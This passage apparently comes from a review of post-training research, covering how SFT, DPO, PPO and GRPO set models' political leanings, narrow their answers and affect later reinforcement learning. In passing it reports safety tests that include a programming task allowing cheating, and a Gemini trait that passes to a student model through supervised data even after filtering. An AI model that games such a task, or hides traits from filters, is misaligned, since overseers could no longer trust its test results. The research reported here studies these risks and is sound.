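| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca model | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca model | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

DPO could override what SFT had set. On abortion, it moved the same Llama model by 0.84 towards support or 0.90 towards opposition, depending on the labels. This is good evidence that the low value gap explains much of the earlier stability.

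The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and only partly shifts the model towards others. This claim fits the Qwen results better than the Llama results, where the average shift towards opposition was slightly larger than the shift towards support.

The paper attributes PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger drifts. But PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model by 0.36 towards opposition, further than DPO did, so the penalty doesn't always prevent drift. It's unclear which model this was, because the paper prints identical drifts for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B after Alpaca training, presumably an error in one of the two tables.

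SimPO has no reference policy or KL penalty, yet it changed the models much less than DPO did. The researchers suggest that its training signal fades once the preferred response leads by the required margin, but changing the margin made little difference. A simpler explanation may be the learning rate, which was 20 times higher for DPO than for SimPO or PPO. Until someone repeats the comparison with matched or separately tuned rates, the results are better evidence about the effect of the data than about differences between the three losses.

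### Removing a preference that SFT has taught

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily further training can remove a political leaning. They used 200 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often choose different answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on eleven mixtures of the two parties' answers, which produced models ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each model again on new mixtures.

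A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made all eleven models agree equally with the two parties. DPO on a balanced mixture changed their starting levels of agreement only slightly.

This difference follows from the two losses. If the supervised examples for a question give each party's answer half the time, the SFT loss is lowest when the model does the same. If half of the comparisons favour each answer, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both answers the same reward, so the best policy under DPO is the reference policy, including its bias.

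DPO can still remove the bias if the comparisons lean the other way. Suppose an SFT model gives the Democratic answer 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. For the optimal policy to give both answers equally often, the odds of a comparison favouring the Republican answer must be 19^β to 1. That is 57% of comparisons when β is 0.1 and 95% when β is 1. In the experiments, models with extreme leanings also needed a clear majority of opposing comparisons. When the later training included GRPO, some models never reached equal agreement with any mixture.

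A political leaning was also easier to reverse if training had already reversed it once. In the two-stage runs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on the opposing party's answers. This flipped 35% to 37% of answers in models whose original leaning had been reversed, and 20% to 26% in models that had kept the same leaning throughout. Two models can therefore give the same survey answers but respond differently to more training.

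### From survey questions to production models

Short opinion questions put to models with no more than 8 billion parameters are a limited basis for conclusions about values. A model's answer about immigration policy may not predict how well it helps an asylum seeker with a form. The results also depend on the supervised dataset, since the same model took different stances after training on WildChat than after training on Alpaca.

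Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* extends the evidence to much larger models and to behaviour. The company's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task that allowed cheating and 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly.

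The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The experiment also can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Still, it suggests that the pattern in *Value Drifts* is not limited to small models or opinion questions.

Reinforcement learning may still have an indirect effect, through the models that write the supervised examples. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a Gemini habit of doubting that the year is 2026. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the new model had the same habit.

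Removing the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's responses with ones from other companies' models largely removed the habit. The Gemini responses left after the 734 prompts were removed had apparently been enough to teach the habit, even though none of them mentioned a date.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained its own SFT models as starting points for DPO, out of concern that existing ones had already acquired values. The researchers took 50,000 of Tülu 3's supervised examples and had a language model flag any that were relevant to any of 66 values. They then fine-tuned their base models on 19,748 of the rest. Filtering like this should remove most explicit opinions, but the Gemini results suggest that some of the teacher models' leanings could remain.

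### SFT also narrows a model's answers

Besides making some stances more common, SFT can make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developer released checkpoints from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

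| Olmo 3 version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

Think's supervised examples came from only two reasoning models. Karouzos and colleagues argue that this left DPO with little diversity to remove, because the preferred and rejected responses both resembled what the model already wrote. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think SFT model but used examples from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The supervised loss therefore does not inevitably reduce diversity. Think and Instruct also used different preference comparisons for DPO, so SFT may not explain the whole difference in DPO's effect.

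Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On mathematics, about 57% to 64% of the drop in variety remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. RL-Zero kept far more variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 93% for Think.

The loss is more worrying on contested questions. On prompts from PRISM, the source of Bhatia and colleagues' questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers became more alike, but the measure doesn't identify which viewpoints disappeared.

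### Proximal supervised fine-tuning

If a narrow starting policy limits later training, a gentler supervised stage might help. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed PPO's method of limiting each update. Their loss compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under π_old, a recent copy of that policy:

ρ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

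Training maximises the average of min(ρ, 1 + ε) over the example tokens, with ε set to 0.28. A token whose probability is more than 28% above its value under π_old contributes no gradient until the researchers refresh π_old, which they do every eight updates. Ordinary SFT has no such limit and keeps raising the token's probability towards 1.

The rule slows large changes but doesn't prevent them. A token's probability could still rise from 10% to 90% over about nine refreshes, because 1.28⁹ is roughly 9. A fixed reference policy is more restrictive. In a mathematics experiment where Zhu and colleagues never refreshed π_old, the model learned much less.

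To test the effect on DPO, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on UltraFeedback's preferred responses and then ran DPO on the full comparisons. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell in steps during ordinary SFT, which they read as a sign of overfitting. Entropy stayed much steadier under the proximal loss. Another language model judged the final answers.

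| Supervised stage | AlpacaEval 2 before DPO | After DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, 5 passes | 12.2% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| Proximal SFT, 10 passes | 12.0% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Proximal SFT, 5 passes | 11.8% | 23.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |

The model with the lowest scores before DPO had the highest scores afterwards. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary SFT had already made the preferred responses very common and the rejected ones rare, so DPO had less to learn from the contrast between them. This explanation seems likely because the supervised stage had used the same preferred responses.

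It's less clear that the new loss caused the improvement, because ordinary SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high. When the researchers cut that rate to a quarter in a separate mathematics experiment, the model's instruction-following score rose from 54.4% to 68.9%. The proximal version scored 73.0%, so a lower rate alone closed more than three-quarters of the gap. They report no similar check for DPO. A developer whose SFT model responds poorly to DPO could therefore try a lower learning rate before adopting a new loss.

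### High SFT scores can mislead

Zhu and colleagues' result means that the SFT model with the best benchmark score can be the wrong one to choose. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found the same problem when reinforcement learning follows SFT. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, then applied GRPO with rewards for correct answers.

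More passes over the same examples kept raising the SFT score, but training for eight passes instead of two led to a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning. Choosing the shortest examples had a similar effect, since they were easier to learn and raised scores quickly, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, extra SFT passes greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it.

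For Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. When the researchers varied the number of examples and passes, two other measurements ranked the candidates better.

| Measurement after SFT | Rank correlation with final score, Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Chance of at least one correct answer in 64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

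The last measurement probably works because a model trained with GRPO can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may do well on one attempt but have few other correct solutions for training to reinforce. Held-out loss can reveal overfitting that accuracy misses, but it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets.

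These results support the InstructGPT researchers' choice to start PPO from a lightly trained SFT model, although Kang and colleagues tested only GRPO on mathematics and left DPO to future work.
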